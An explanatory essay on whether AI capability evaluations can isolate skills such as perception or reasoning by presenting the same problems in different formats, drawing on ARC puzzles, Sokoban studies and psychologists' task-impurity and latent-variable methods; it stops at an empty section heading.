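# Can capability evaluations isolate one skill by changing the input format?

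## What it means to change a task's format

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A task's format is how the problem is presented to the model, for example as a string of symbols, a description in ordinary language, a picture of text, or a diagram. Evaluators often give a model the same problems in two formats and compare the scores. If the scores differ, they tend to attribute the difference to a single skill, such as perception or reasoning. Similarly, a teacher might read a question aloud to a pupil who failed it on paper, to learn whether the pupil had trouble with the subject or with reading.

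### One puzzle in three formats

Much of this work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the puzzles, reports that the official files hold two to ten example pairs per puzzle, typically three.

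In one of these puzzles every starting grid has ten rows and nine columns, with a grey column down the middle. These are the middle six rows of the first example, before and after (white squares stand in for the grey):

```
⬛⬛⬛🟨⬜⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟨
⬛⬛⬛🟨⬜🟨🟨⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛🟨🟨
⬛⬛🟩🟩⬜⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛🟩🟩
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬜⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟩
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬜🟩🟩🟩⬛  →  ⬛🟩🟩🟩
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬜⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟩
```

The rule is to fold the right half over the grey column onto the left half and keep only the left. Here are the same rows as lists of integers, where 0 is black, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey:

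```
[0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0]  →  [0, 0, 0, 4]
[0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 4, 4, 0, 0]  →  [0, 0, 4, 4]
[0, 0, 3, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0]  →  [0, 0, 3, 3]
[0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0]  →  [0, 0, 0, 3]
[0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 3, 3, 3, 0]  →  [0, 3, 3, 3]
[0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0]  →  [0, 0, 0, 3]
```

A description of the starting grid in words might read, "A grey column divides a black grid. A vertical line of two yellow cells above four green ones runs along the column's left side, and one more green cell is to the left of the topmost green one. On the right, a bar of two yellow cells touches the column, and three rows lower, a bar of three green cells also touches it."

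People find the integer version much harder. The neat layout above makes it look easier than it is, because a language model receives the whole puzzle as one unbroken run of brackets, commas and 480 digits. In *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post, an OpenAI engineer prints this puzzle in that form and doubts that most people could solve it. This is one engineer's judgement, not an experimental result, but anyone who tries the digits will probably agree. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) offers a reason: people see symmetries and rotations at once in a coloured grid, but working them out from coordinates is tedious.

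Models have tended to show the opposite pattern. Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73% right on the first attempt. Without programming tools, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, got 77.1% right from integers and 5.6% from pictures. The newest version of ARC, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces static grids with turn-based environments that an agent must explore. Researchers still use the static grids to study how models handle pictures.

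### How a model takes in text and images

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. Software splits the text into tokens, short units from a fixed vocabulary such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the sequence through many layers in which each position can use information from the others. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token given the previous ones, p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

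A grid of integers therefore arrives as a single line. Horizontal neighbours stay close together, but vertical neighbours end up a full row apart. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas pointed out in late 2024 that digits belonging to one object could be 60 tokens apart in a large grid. In anokas's earlier tests, letting models attempt the puzzles column by column as well as row by row had as much as doubled their scores. So even within text, the order of the digits is part of the format.

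An image instead goes through a vision encoder, a separate neural network that divides the picture into small square patches (16 by 16 pixels is a common size), turns each patch into a vector, and refines each vector using the others. A connecting module then converts the result into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for text. The language model works as before, except that its predictions also depend on the visual tokens: p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v₁, …, vₘ). The design does not require a written description of the picture at any step.

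The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an example from the Qwen Team, a family of models in which a module connects the encoder to the language model. The module merges each two-by-two block of the encoder's output into one visual token. The model also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. The developers trained only the connecting module in the first stage, then trained all three parts together.

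Pictures keep the two-dimensional layout that text flattens, but Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) hypothesise that the patches a vision model splits an image into can distort a grid when their size does not fit the cells. If patches are 16 pixels wide, a cell 32 pixels wide spans exactly two, but cells 24 pixels wide leave some patches containing two colours.

Most models have a separate visual encoder, but some do not. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models that feed image patches almost directly into the language model, and found that its early layers performed the encoder's function. These models needed more computation than models with an encoder to reach the same prediction accuracy on image data. Extrapolating the trend, Chen and colleagues expect them to catch up at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth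 of what a recent flagship model uses. Such a model has no distinct part that an evaluator could identify as the one responsible for "seeing".

### Four kinds of change

The phrase "the same problem in another format" covers at least four different operations.

The mildest format change is to turn text into a picture of that text. The words stay the same, but the model has to read them from pixels. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared the two versions on knowledge questions and found an average loss of 15.2 points across 18 models. The effect can vary widely between models. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models school arithmetic problems, among other tests. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.6% on text to 30.7% on pictures of the text, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 95.8% to 96.5%. The choice of font alone could change accuracy by as much as 47 points, with a handwriting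 font lowering it the most. On questions about scientific articles, most models did better with images of the real pages than with the extracted text. Any single estimate of how much accuracy models lose by reading from images would therefore depend heavily on which images the evaluator made.

Another operation replaces one notation for an object with a different one. Chess players can record a position as a diagram of the board or as a line of characters, in which letters stand for pieces, digits count empty squares and slashes separate the rows. A reader can reconstruct either version exactly from the other, but the diagram makes it easy to see that a bishop attacks a rook, while a player with only the string must first rebuild the board. The ARC grid can likewise be presented as colours or as integers. The integers give the exact value of every cell, while *Think Visually, Reason Textually*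 reports that models given a 20-by-20 grid as an image often confuse a cell's value with those of nearby cells.

Replacing a picture with a description in words changes the task further, because someone has to decide what to mention. The description of the puzzle above speaks of a "column", a "line" and "bars", so the solver no longer has to group cells into objects. Adding that the column "divides the grid into two halves to be compared" would have given away most of the answer, and leaving out the position of one cell would have made the puzzle impossible. *TokenSwap* (2026) describes a test that instead replaces individual concepts in a written question with pictures. Models' scores fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more. To check whether the longer input caused the drop, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. They concluded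 that length did not explain it.

Finally, an evaluator can change the form of the answer. In the ConceptARC comparison, people drew their solutions in a grid editor, whereas the models had to write out a matrix of integers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes a similar setup in which the model sees coloured grids with a colour key and must reply only in digits, one row per line, between two markers. Besides finding the rule, the model has to translate colours into numbers and get the grid's dimensions right. How strictly answers are graded can also affect scores. When Beger and colleagues also accepted grids written with brackets or commas, some models' scores on the text version rose, while scores on the picture version did not change.

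### What a test is meant to measure

Whether any of these changes can isolate a skill is a measurement question that psychologists and educators faced long before AI. In a spelling bee, where children spell words aloud before an audience, we can directly observe how many words a child spells correctly, but not the child's ability to spell. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, call the observable thing a criterion and the ability behind it a construct. For example, accuracy on ARC puzzles is a criterion, and inductive reasoning is a construct. An evaluation's target skill is the one construct it is meant to isolate.

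Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a conclusion about the construct, the ability being tested. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a test captures all the components of the ability and only those components. A spelling bee with only three-letter words would miss much of what spelling involves, while one that requires a clear speaking voice would test speech as well as spelling. As Getting Smart's *Pathological Explanations for Learning Differences* notes, a child with a severe speech impairment may lose despite knowing how to spell every word, and letting the child type the answers removes the obstacle without making the words any easier.

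Speaking aloud is an auxiliary demand here, meaning something a task requires that is not part of the target skill. What counts as auxiliary depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. Getting Smart's other example is a chart of letters that a child must read from twenty feet away. The distance is necessary in an eye test, but it is an auxiliary demand in a test of the alphabet. anokas took 39 ARC grid puzzles that o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, had solved and doubled every row and column, which enlarged the pictures without changing the rules. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Keeping track of a long string of digits is an auxiliary demand if the tester wants to measure rule-finding, but it is the target skill if the tester wants to know whether the model can process large tables.

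A related distinction is between performance, what someone scores on a test, and competence, the capacity the test is meant to measure. A child who misspells "rhythm" on stage at a spelling contest but writes it correctly at home has the competence despite the failed performance. Another child may perform well by memorising the contest's published word list and still be a poor speller. Beger and colleagues found something like the first case in o3, which stated the intended rule correctly in about 27% of the picture puzzles where it produced a wrong grid.

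### The inference in question

Many comparisons of formats rely on the same reasoning. An evaluator gives a model the same problems in two formats and finds a format gap, a difference between the two scores. Because the problems are the same, the evaluator assumes that both versions require the target skill equally and differ in one auxiliary demand. If so, the gap measures how well the model handles that demand, and the higher score measures the target skill without its interference. Applied to o3's scores of 77.1% and 5.6%, this reasoning suggests that the model reasons well about grids but sees them badly.

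The conclusion may be right, but the two scores alone don't establish it. Sun and colleagues found that models given text as an image wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the step-by-step working they produced for plain text. In those cases, changing the format altered how the models approached the problem as well as what they had to see. Neuropsychologists face a similar difficulty when they draw conclusions from patients who fail one task and pass another (a single dissociation), or from two patients with opposite failures (a double dissociation).

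Researchers have given four answers to the question of when, if ever, changing a task's format isolates a skill. Some hold that a well-chosen change does, because it removes one demand and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Others reply that no format gives a pure measure, since every task draws on abilities besides the one it is meant to test (the problem of task impurity), and a new format only changes the mix of abilities. A more generous view is that the format in which a model does best reveals the skill, and failures in other formats reflect unrelated obstacles. The strictest view is that a real skill carries over to other formats, so a model that can apply a rule to digits but not to coloured squares has learned something narrower than the rule.

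## The view that a change of format isolates a skill

The view that a well-chosen change of format isolates a skill rests on subtracting one score from the other. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, do this with Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. They give a model each board both as a picture and as a grid of text symbols, and the instructions differ only in the sentence that explains the input. For a task s, they define the visual cost as

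Δ(s) = Acc_text(s) − Acc_image(s),

where Acc is the percentage of correct answers. Because the two versions carry the same information, they take Δ to be the accuracy a model loses by reading the board from pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, solved 32.4% of levels from text and 5.8% from pictures when it could see the updated board every few moves, a visual cost of 26.6 points. The levels it still failed with text can't be due to misread pixels, so Zhang and colleagues put those down to trouble with applying the rules or planning.

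Other researchers replace the picture with a description. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), vision-language models describe images and a text-only model answers questions from the descriptions. The paper argues that errors in the text-only model's reasoning cannot come from visual perception, since a different model processed the images. With descriptions from the larger vision-language models, the text-only model answered over 75% of the questions correctly.

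Comparing results on the same problems in two formats has an important advantage over comparing results between benchmarks, because each problem acts as its own control. A puzzle's rule is equally obscure in both formats, so its difficulty should cancel out. We judge people in the same way. If someone gave up on an ARC puzzle printed as digits and solved it a minute later as a coloured grid, we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at finding rules.

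### Describing each picture separately

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, applied this argument to ARC-style puzzles, on which models had long done worse than people. They suspected that the models failed mostly at perception, which they define as recognising meaningful objects in a raw image. Many researchers had taken the gap as a sign of weak reasoning. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as working out the pattern that connects those objects across the examples.

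They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a reduced version of ARC with smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules. Bongard-LOGO presents two groups of computer-generated drawings. The drawings in one group share a concept that the other group lacks, and the solver must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, six scenes show objects next to a pink board that may light up. For each new set of objects, the solver must answer that the board will light up, that it will stay dark, or that the evidence is not enough to tell.

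In the standard one-stage condition, a model receives all of a puzzle's pictures at once and answers. The two-stage condition begins with a model describing each picture in words without seeing any of the others. The prompt is the same for every puzzle in a set, and directs the model to things that people notice without effort, such as objects and their colours and shapes. A model then receives the whole puzzle with the descriptions added. If (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are the example pairs, xₙ₊₁ is the test picture and g(x) is the description of x, the inputs are:

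- One stage: (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁
- Two stages: (x₁, g(x₁), y₁, g(y₁)), …, (xₙ, g(xₙ), yₙ, g(yₙ)), (xₙ₊₁, g(xₙ₊₁))

The design depends on the model describing each picture in isolation. If it saw the "before" and "after" grids together, it could write that the right half had moved onto the left, which would give away the rule. Because it sees each grid alone, it can't know what changed, so Wang and colleagues attribute any improvement solely to easier perception.

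They first had the same model write the descriptions and solve the puzzles:

| Puzzles | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The improvements are similar in size, but they mean different things because the chance of guessing correctly differs between the benchmarks. Guessing would score 50% on Bongard-LOGO, which has two possible answers. ACRE has three, so if each prediction counts separately, LLaVA-1.5 with its own descriptions was close to chance. On Mini-ARC, the solver must produce an entire grid, so guessing would almost never work. The score there more than doubled, although GPT-4o still failed four out of five puzzles.

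Wang and colleagues then divided the work between two models. On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when it reasoned from descriptions by GPT-4o, a much stronger model that scored 93% working alone in one stage. GPT-4o's descriptions closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models working alone, without any change to the model that did the reasoning.

### Where the models went wrong

To check this interpretation, Wang and colleagues read through the models' written reasoning on 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They divided the task into four steps and assigned each failure to one of them:

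| Step that failed | Mini-ARC, one stage | Mini-ARC, two stages | Bongard-LOGO, one stage | Bongard-LOGO, two stages | ACRE, one stage | ACRE, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the examples | 38 | 22 | 25 | 10 | 29 | 22 |
| Inferring the rule | 4 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Perceiving the test picture | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Applying the rule | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 37 | 38 | 27 | 38 | 32 |

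On Mini-ARC, 39 of the 44 one-stage errors were perceptual. When GPT-4o described the ACRE scenes for LLaVA-1.5, the perceptual errors disappeared, and the nine remaining errors were all failures to infer the rule. Wang and colleagues attributed about 80% of the failures across their experiments to perception. They conclude that ARC-style benchmarks mix perception with reasoning and may overstate how badly models reason.

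The coding overstates the role of perception because the researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. This convention is sensible, since a model that misreads the examples has little chance of finding the right rule. But such a failure leaves unclear whether the model could have found the rule from a correct reading. In the 39 errors, perception failed first, and some of them would have remained failures with perfect perception.

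The two-stage results suggest how many perceptual errors were masking reasoning errors. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perceptual errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the model solved only seven more puzzles. Most of that increase came from failures to infer the rule, which rose from 4 to 9. On Bongard-LOGO, perceptual errors fell by 19 and reasoning errors rose by eight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some perceptual errors turned into reasoning errors, but emphasise that most of the gains came from better perception. GPT-4o perceived these puzzles poorly, and it was also worse at reasoning about them than the one-stage errors suggested.

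### What a description does besides help a model see

A description could make a puzzle easier to reason about as well as easier to see. Wang and colleagues argue that their design doesn't make induction easier, because each description is based on only one picture. They say induction may even become slightly harder, since the model has more information to sift through.

This deals with clues that depend on comparing pictures, but a single picture can also give a clue. In the folding puzzle, a model that saw only the first grid could mention its two halves, which is most of the answer. Wang and colleagues also wrote separate prompts for each benchmark, and anyone who knows that Mini-ARC's rules concern objects will write a prompt that asks for objects.

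Naming the objects in a grid helps even when the solver cannot misread the cells. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes an ARC solver that starts from the exact colour value of every cell. Its first stage still groups the cells into objects and records their positions and sizes, and a language model may add labels for shapes or cavities when these simplify the later reasoning. A solver that receives such a list therefore has less abstraction to do, as well as less perception.

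The word "perception" can be used so broadly that it includes reasoning. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, compared ways of presenting scenes from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the benchmark, and graded them against an answer key. A plain listing of every cell scored 3 points out of 28. Adding guesses about each object's role in the game, and a way to test each guess, raised the score to 20. Adding computed relations, such as which areas are reachable, raised it to 25. Banwait concludes that perception is the main obstacle in these games. But deciding that a coloured block is probably the player's character is an inference, which most people would call reasoning. Banwait's comparison of digits with images is also very weak evidence, because it rests on a single run of one model on one game level.

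Bongard problems, the 1970 puzzles that inspired Bongard-LOGO, show why perception is hard to separate from reasoning. In one of them, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one. Someone describing a single drawing would not know to mention its neck. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) argues that the essence of these puzzles is having to define new visual features for each problem. If so, the features a solver needs to see depend on the rules it is considering. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023), which uses photographs, goes further and claims that no system, however powerful its models, could succeed by describing each picture separately and reasoning afterwards.

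The 11-point gain on Bongard-LOGO doesn't refute this, because Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the descriptions along with the pictures, so the model could still check an idea against the drawings. The two-stage condition therefore adds a second source of the same information but doesn't remove the demand to read images.

When GPT-4o both describes a grid and reasons from the description, anything correct in the description is information it could already extract from the grid. Its vision encoder was the same in both conditions, so better vision can't explain the improvement. Something about the one-stage task, perhaps having to handle many pictures while looking for a rule, must have kept the model from using what it could see. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models which struggled with images did markedly better when reasoning from their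 own captions. They conclude that the limitation often lies in integrating visual information, and not only in perceiving it or reasoning in language.

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities more clearly, using edited pictures. It asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count parts of familiar things in altered images, such as the legs of a pig with an extra leg. The model was right 4.2% of the time from the image and 100% of the time when a sentence gave the true count. When asked to draw a box around each part, it drew the right number of boxes in 28.6% of cases. In roughly a quarter of the questions, therefore, the model located every part and still gave the wrong count. Ding and colleagues treat this as a third type of failure, in which a model sees the evidence but doesn't use it. Subtracting one score from the other would miss this failure, because it would attribute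 the whole gap of almost 96 points to perception.

Writing descriptions also takes extra computation. For a Mini-ARC puzzle with three example pairs and a test grid, a model has to write seven descriptions before it starts on the answer. Wang and colleagues had no control condition in which the model did an equal amount of extra work without describing anything. In Ding and colleagues' tests, letting Qwen3-VL-8B reason step by step and taking a vote over five attempts raised its accuracy on geometry problems from 54.1% to 72.5% with the same images, which suggests that extra computation could matter. The effect isn't reliable, since the same procedure lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 79.7% on questions about whether an object was present. But extra computation is still a plausible alternative explanation for gains of 11 to 13 points, particularly as Sun and colleagues found that models reason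 more briefly when they work from images.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the ACRE experiment with two models. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. Both conditions had a description stage, so the difference must come from the descriptions' content. This is the paper's best evidence that a weak model failed because it lacked good visual information. But ACRE scenes are also the easiest to describe, because each is little more than a list of objects and the state of a board.

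### Results with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5 is older. None of the later studies discussed here reran Wang and colleagues' puzzles, but several tested newer models with similar designs.

In the closest study, *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) added written descriptions to 209 visual puzzles made from images of real-world objects. People checked that the descriptions neither hinted at the rule nor favoured an answer. The descriptions raised LLaVA-1.6's score by 9.8 to 41.7 points, depending on the type of puzzle. GPT-4o, which already solved most of the puzzles, gained only 2.0 to 5.9 points. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caution that part of the benefit may come from having the information as text, rather than from correcting what the model saw.

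They didn't try this with the two newest models in that part of the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Instead, each model described a puzzle and then solved it in the same response. Even when the description was correct, Claude Opus 5 answered about 9% of puzzles wrongly and GPT-5.6 Sol about 12%. Judging by the published percentages, they did about as well when the description was wrong, with Claude Opus 5 answering 27 of 30 puzzles correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 28 of 32. The much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 69% right with a correct description and 23% with an incorrect one. These are small numbers, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a description marked as wrong may still have been adequate. Still, faulty descriptions seem to explain many of the weak model's failures but few of the strong models'.

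Two other studies mostly did not reproduce the gain from a model's own descriptions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, had four open models describe images without seeing the question and then answer from the description alone. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 44.0% to 55.9% on physics problems when its own captions replaced the diagrams, but four open models stayed about the same or got slightly worse. On geometry problems, human-written captions raised those four models' scores by 7 to 21 points, while their own captions lowered them. Both studies removed the image, so lost detail may have cancelled out some of the benefit that Wang and colleagues observed.

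Another likely reason is that some newer models describe pictures without being asked. *EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) tested QVQ-72B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on ARC-like puzzles. The model consistently first converted the images into text and then reasoned from the text. For such a model, the one-stage condition already contains two stages, so a separate description step should add little.

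Experiments with stronger describers give Wang and colleagues more support. Yang and colleagues took the questions that each of their four models got wrong and tried two remedies. They either gave the model a description written by a frontier model (Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna) or had the frontier model reason from the original model's description. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning for all four models. On MME, a general benchmark, the more effective remedy depended on the model. The two remedies fixed some of the same errors, so the results don't divide a model's failures into a perceptual share and a reasoning share.

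The strongest models sometimes show no clear gap between text and pictures. With regular updates of the board, GPT-6.1 solved 85.3% of Sokoban levels from text and 81.3% from pictures, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with pictures. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish either difference from zero. But the result depends on how they drew the boards. On mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the right row and column for a marked cell only 43.3% of the time. Adding numbers along the edges raised this to 88.8%, which suggests that its difficulty was counting rows and columns.

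A model with poor vision can also show a small gap between its text and image scores. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to plan a whole Sokoban solution at once, it scored only 7.6 points lower from images than from text, because it failed most levels even from text. On simple mazes with regular updates, where planning was easier, the gap was 37.7 points. Subtracting one score from the other isolates a skill only if removing one demand leaves all other processing unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion.

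### Testing the diagnosis by training

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they had identified the right problem from the gap. They trained only the parts of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that process images, using 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of cells, and left the language model as it was. Accuracy at locating a cell in a picture rose from 23.3% to 90.8%. The model also became much better at predicting the result of a single move from a picture (50.0% to 89.3%) and at solving Sokoban with regular updates (5.8% to 20.4%), although the training included neither task. Its scores on text input changed little.

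Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture, had failed to predict single moves even from text. After training on the same questions, it located cells perfectly, but its predictions from pictures stayed at 20.7%, about chance. The format comparison therefore correctly predicted which model would benefit from better vision. This supports the view much more strongly than a difference in scores does, because the researchers changed one component and saw how this affected the rest of the task.

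The same experiment counts against treating the text score as a measure of reasoning alone. After the training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 67.1% of mazes in one attempt when given pictures, up from 13.8%, but only 52.0% when given text. The part of the model that does the reasoning was identical in both cases, so some of the failures on text must have come from reading the maze from rows of symbols.

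## The view that no format gives a pure measure

The maze result fits the more sceptical view that no format measures a skill in isolation, because a new format only replaces one set of auxiliary demands with another.

Psychologists call this difficulty the task impurity problem. It came up in research on executive functions, the control processes that let people resist a habit, switch between tasks or keep track of changing information. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, credit the point to Burgess (1997) and Phillips (1997). An executive function works by controlling other mental processes, so every test of it also tests those processes. A low score on a single test therefore doesn't show that the function is impaired.

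Miyake and Friedman (2012) illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which a person might see the word GREEN printed in red and have to say "red". Testers use it to measure how well people override the automatic response of reading the word. But the score also reflects how quickly someone processes colours and speaks, so a slow speaker with excellent self-control may score worse than a fast speaker with less.

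Researchers often try to remove these influences by subtraction, much as Zhang and colleagues subtracted image scores from text scores. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015) describe one such method in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*. Researchers time people on neutral items, such as a row of asterisks, and compare this with their time on conflicting words. The difference should no longer depend on how fast a person speaks, but Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016) argue in *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* that it still depends partly on how fast the person processes words and colours. If someone reads quickly but recognises colours slowly, the word has more time to interfere.

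### What each format demands

Inductive reasoning resembles an executive function in that it needs something to work on. Nobody can infer a rule without examples, and the examples have to come in some format. For an ARC grid, the exchange of demands looks roughly like this:

| Format | What the solver is spared | What the solver must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | Telling colours apart and finding the edges of cells | Working out which digits lie above one another in a line of symbols |
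| Coloured image | Rebuilding rows and columns | Locating and counting cells |
| Description in words | Grouping cells into objects | Working out positions from phrases such as "three rows lower" |

The integers remove the need for vision, but the solver must still reconstruct the columns. If it can't, it will miss a vertical line just as it would if it couldn't see the line, so the integers aren't a neutral baseline.

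### Why two scores leave the skill unknown

A simple calculation shows how much the impurity matters. Suppose a model solves a puzzle only if it finds the rule, which happens with probability r, and also handles the format without a mistake. Call the probability of the latter a for text and b for images. If finding the rule and handling the format are independent, then

text score = r × a

image score = r × b.

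Now suppose the model scores 0.60 on text and 0.30 on images. At least two very different models would produce these scores:

| | r (finds the rule) | a (handles text) | b (handles images) | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Model A reads text perfectly but misses the rule in four puzzles out of ten, while Model B always finds the rule but mishandles the text in four out of ten, so both score 0.60 on text. Dividing each model's image score by its text score gives b/a = 0.5, which means both models handle images half as reliably as text. The division cancels r, the rate at which a model finds the rule. The scores show only that r lies between 0.60 and 1, because a, the rate at which a model handles text correctly, cannot exceed 1.

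Subtracting one format's score from the other's doesn't help either. The format gap is r(a − b), which equals 0.30 for both models, although the loss in handling the format, a − b, is 0.50 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B. A third format would add another equation but also another unknown. An evaluator could try to estimate the value of a directly by asking the model to copy the grid, but copying is also an impure test, because a model can reproduce a line of digits perfectly without working out which ones are vertical neighbours.

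The uncertainty is smaller when a model does well in one of the formats. o3 scored 77.1% on the text version of ConceptARC, so its r is between 0.771 and 1. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored only 32.4% on Sokoban from text, so its r could be anywhere from 0.324 to 1. Its two scores would fit even a model that planned perfectly but mishandled about two-thirds of the text boards.

The same model's maze scores after training narrow the range. It scored 67.1% from pictures, so r is at least 0.671. It scored 52.0% from text, so a is at most 0.52 ÷ 0.671, or about 0.77. Even on the assumption most favourable to text, the model mishandled more than a fifth of the mazes it was given as text.

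Demands that both formats share are harder to detect, because they cancel out along with r. In the ConceptARC comparison, both formats required the model to write its answer as digits. A model that wrote each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 900 cells of one of ARC's largest grids right only 41% of the time. Both scores would fall by the same proportion, and an evaluator who looked only at the gap between them would mistake the loss for weak reasoning.

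It is generous to assume that the two kinds of failure are independent. A larger grid can make the rule harder to find as well as the digits harder to track. When it does, both failures will tend to occur on the same puzzles, and the scores will no longer be simple products.

### Estimating what many tasks share

Psychologists who accept that every task is impure usually measure a skill with several tasks that require it but otherwise have little in common, then estimate statistically what the scores share. Miyake and Friedman call this a latent-variable approach, because it treats the skill as a variable that nobody observes directly.

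Researchers have used three tests, for example, to measure how well people switch between tasks. In one, people classify shapes by colour or by outline, depending on a cue. In another, they see pairs of one number and one letter, and classify them by whether the number is odd or by whether the letter is a vowel. In the third, they sort things by size or by whether they are alive. All three tests require switching, but someone who is slow to recognise colours is at a disadvantage only in the first.

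The basic model says that a person's score on task i is

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ,

where f is the person's level on the shared factor, λᵢ is the task's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and eᵢ is everything else, including auxiliary demands and luck. If the eᵢ of different tasks are unrelated, and all the variables are on a standard scale, the correlation between tasks i and j is simply λᵢλⱼ. Three tasks then give three correlations, which is enough to find three loadings. If the correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, for example, the loadings must be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in scores that the factor explains, so here the best of the three tasks is 49% factor and 51% something else.

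Real tests can be less pure than that. Miyake and Friedman report that, in a large sample of twins, the factors left 50% to 84% of the variation in each of nine tasks unexplained. Any one of these tasks, used alone, would therefore measure mostly other things.

The method can also show that a familiar skill does not form a separate factor in the data. The Stroop task was one of three tests of inhibition, the ability to override an automatic response. Once Miyake and Friedman had accounted for a factor common to all nine tasks, the three inhibition tests had nothing further in common. They did find separate factors for switching between tasks and for updating information in memory. If evaluators applied the method to AI, they might find that "visual perception" or "inductive reasoning" does not form a separate factor either.

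Testing many models in this way can recover part of what one model's two scores leave unknown. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums: log(text score) = log r + log a, and log(image score) = log r + log b. If r, a and b vary independently across models, the two log scores vary together only because they share log r, so their covariance equals the variance of log r. An evaluator would then learn how much models differ in the skill, but not the value of r for any of them. But if models that handle text well also tend to handle images well, the covariance will also reflect that tendency.

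Snyder and colleagues state that averaging scores over tasks filters out the influence of other abilities only if the tasks have no other requirements in common. A dozen reasoning tests that all present grids as digits would not meet this condition, because a model that loses track of long strings would do worse on every one.

### Crossing skills with formats

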